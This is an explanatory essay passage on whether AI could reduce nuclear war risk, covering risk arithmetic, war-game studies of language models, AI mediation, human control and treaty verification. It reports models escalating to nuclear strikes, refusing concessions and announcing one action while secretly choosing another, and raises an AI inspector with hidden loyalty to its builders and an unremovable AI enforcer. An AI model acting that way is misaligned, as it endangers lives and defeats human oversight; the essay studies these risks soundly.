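An AI that searched through millions of combinations of failures might well have found the faulty wiring. But adding AI to the system also adds new interactions, and two AI monitors trained on the same data could make the same mistake. Perrow's argument also doesn't establish how often such accidents happen, and no false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch. At 95% confidence, though, the 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb rule out only a risk above about 3.8% a year.

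### Why a lower risk is not a solution

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year and AI cut it in half, the chance of war over a century would fall only from 63% to 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Halving the risk would be extremely valuable, but it would mostly delay war. War would become more likely than not after 138 years instead of 69.

Removing one cause completely has a similar effect. If accidents account for 0.4 percentage points of the 1% yearly risk and AI prevents all of them, the chance of nuclear war over a century is still 45%. Lowering that to about 1% requires cutting the yearly risk a hundredfold, which means dealing with nearly every cause.

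Nobody could easily confirm that the risk had fallen, either. Doctors can adjust a cancer treatment because a blood test shows them within weeks whether it is working. But if a government cut the risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5% a year, the next decade would probably pass without a war, as it probably would have if the risk had stayed at 1%.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how AI models behave as leaders by having eight copies of a model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly. The four models with safety training rarely chose nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in a scenario with no initial conflict. A version of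 GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

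Three games involved all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less support for nuclear use among AI models than Payne did. The study gave eight models 151 expert-written situations and asked for one recommendation in each, repeating every question five times. In the 76 situations about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The difference is probably due largely to the set-up, since Payne's models had to win a long contest against an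 opponent, while these models only had to give advice.

The advice was not very stable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a difference that is harder to defend when it kept the situation identical and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

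These experiments are a good reason not to let such models make nuclear decisions and not to rely on a single answer from one. They are much weaker evidence about real leaders. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and every game produced a winner, which rewards risks that a real leader might refuse. Real leaders also make concessions, as in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so nobody knows whether human experts would have been more consistent. None of the three larger studies tested whether a leader would follow the models' advice. The models are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026 and far short of superintelligence.

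### AI as a mediator

The best-known experiment in AI mediation is more encouraging. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their "Habermas Machine" in *Science* in October 2024. In small groups, people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

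A smaller study that year by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues used 50 invented disputes. In 84% of cases, evaluators rated a model's messages to the two parties at least as good as those written by people.

Both results suggest that AI can help people find wording they can accept. But the human mediators in the DeepMind study were ordinary participants, not diplomats. The participants had no armies or military secrets, and little to gain by misstating their views. They gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a leader who signs a treaty may lose territory, weapons or office.

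Mediation between states can work when both trust the mediator. Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over three small islands in 1978, but they accepted the Pope's mediation, which led to a treaty in 1984. The Pope succeeded more because both countries were largely Catholic than because he was cleverer than their diplomats. Neither China nor the United States would have the same reason to trust an AI that the other had built.

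### Keeping people in charge

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. These are political statements, and no inspectors check whether states follow them.

They also leave a lot open. For instance, a person can formally make the decision while relying entirely on a machine's assessment. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's judgment and fired, killing both airmen. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI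 Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is already entering nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear state to review its own systems.

Leaders may also see an advantage in giving up control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments, which Payne cites, suggest that people find a threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out. This follows Fearon's logic, because a leader who cannot back down is not bluffing. But with an automated system, no one in Petrov's position could stop a launch after a false alarm.

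### Verification and binding agreements

Today's models may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence might make agreements easy to check and hard to break, which would address the causes of war that good advice does not.

Checking whether countries are obeying an arms treaty is the easier part to imagine. New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If a country hid illegal weapons at 10 of 1,000 declared sites, 18 random inspections would have about a 17% chance of finding any. If AI and cheap sensors allowed inspectors to check 300 sites, the chance would be 97%. Finding weapons at undeclared sites would be harder, though an AI could compare more satellite images, shipping records and purchases than any human team can.

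States also resist inspections because inspectors could learn secrets, including where to aim a first strike. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. An AI inspector might do the same for a whole arsenal by examining everything, reporting only whether the country had kept its promise, and then being erased. Both sides would first need to be sure the inspector had no hidden loyalty to its builders, and nobody can yet check this reliably in an advanced AI.

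Enforcement is harder. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, with no country able to veto the punishment of cheats. The United States offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A superintelligence might divide disarmament into steps so small that a country would gain little by cheating on any one of them. But the last step would still be dangerous, because ten hidden bombs matter far more when everyone else has none.

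Neither Fearon's nor Perrow's work proves that such an arrangement could never hold, so neither establishes the permanent limit that Jogalekar claims. But an arrangement that states accept freely is very different from one that a single country or an AI imposes on them. An enforcer strong enough to disarm every nuclear power could also rule them, and there might be no way to remove it if it went wrong. If the chance of its going wrong were 0.5% a year, the chance over a century would be 39%, the same as that of nuclear war after AI had halved the risk. A government that expected such an enforcer would also have the reason Fearon gives for attacking before the enforcer was ready.
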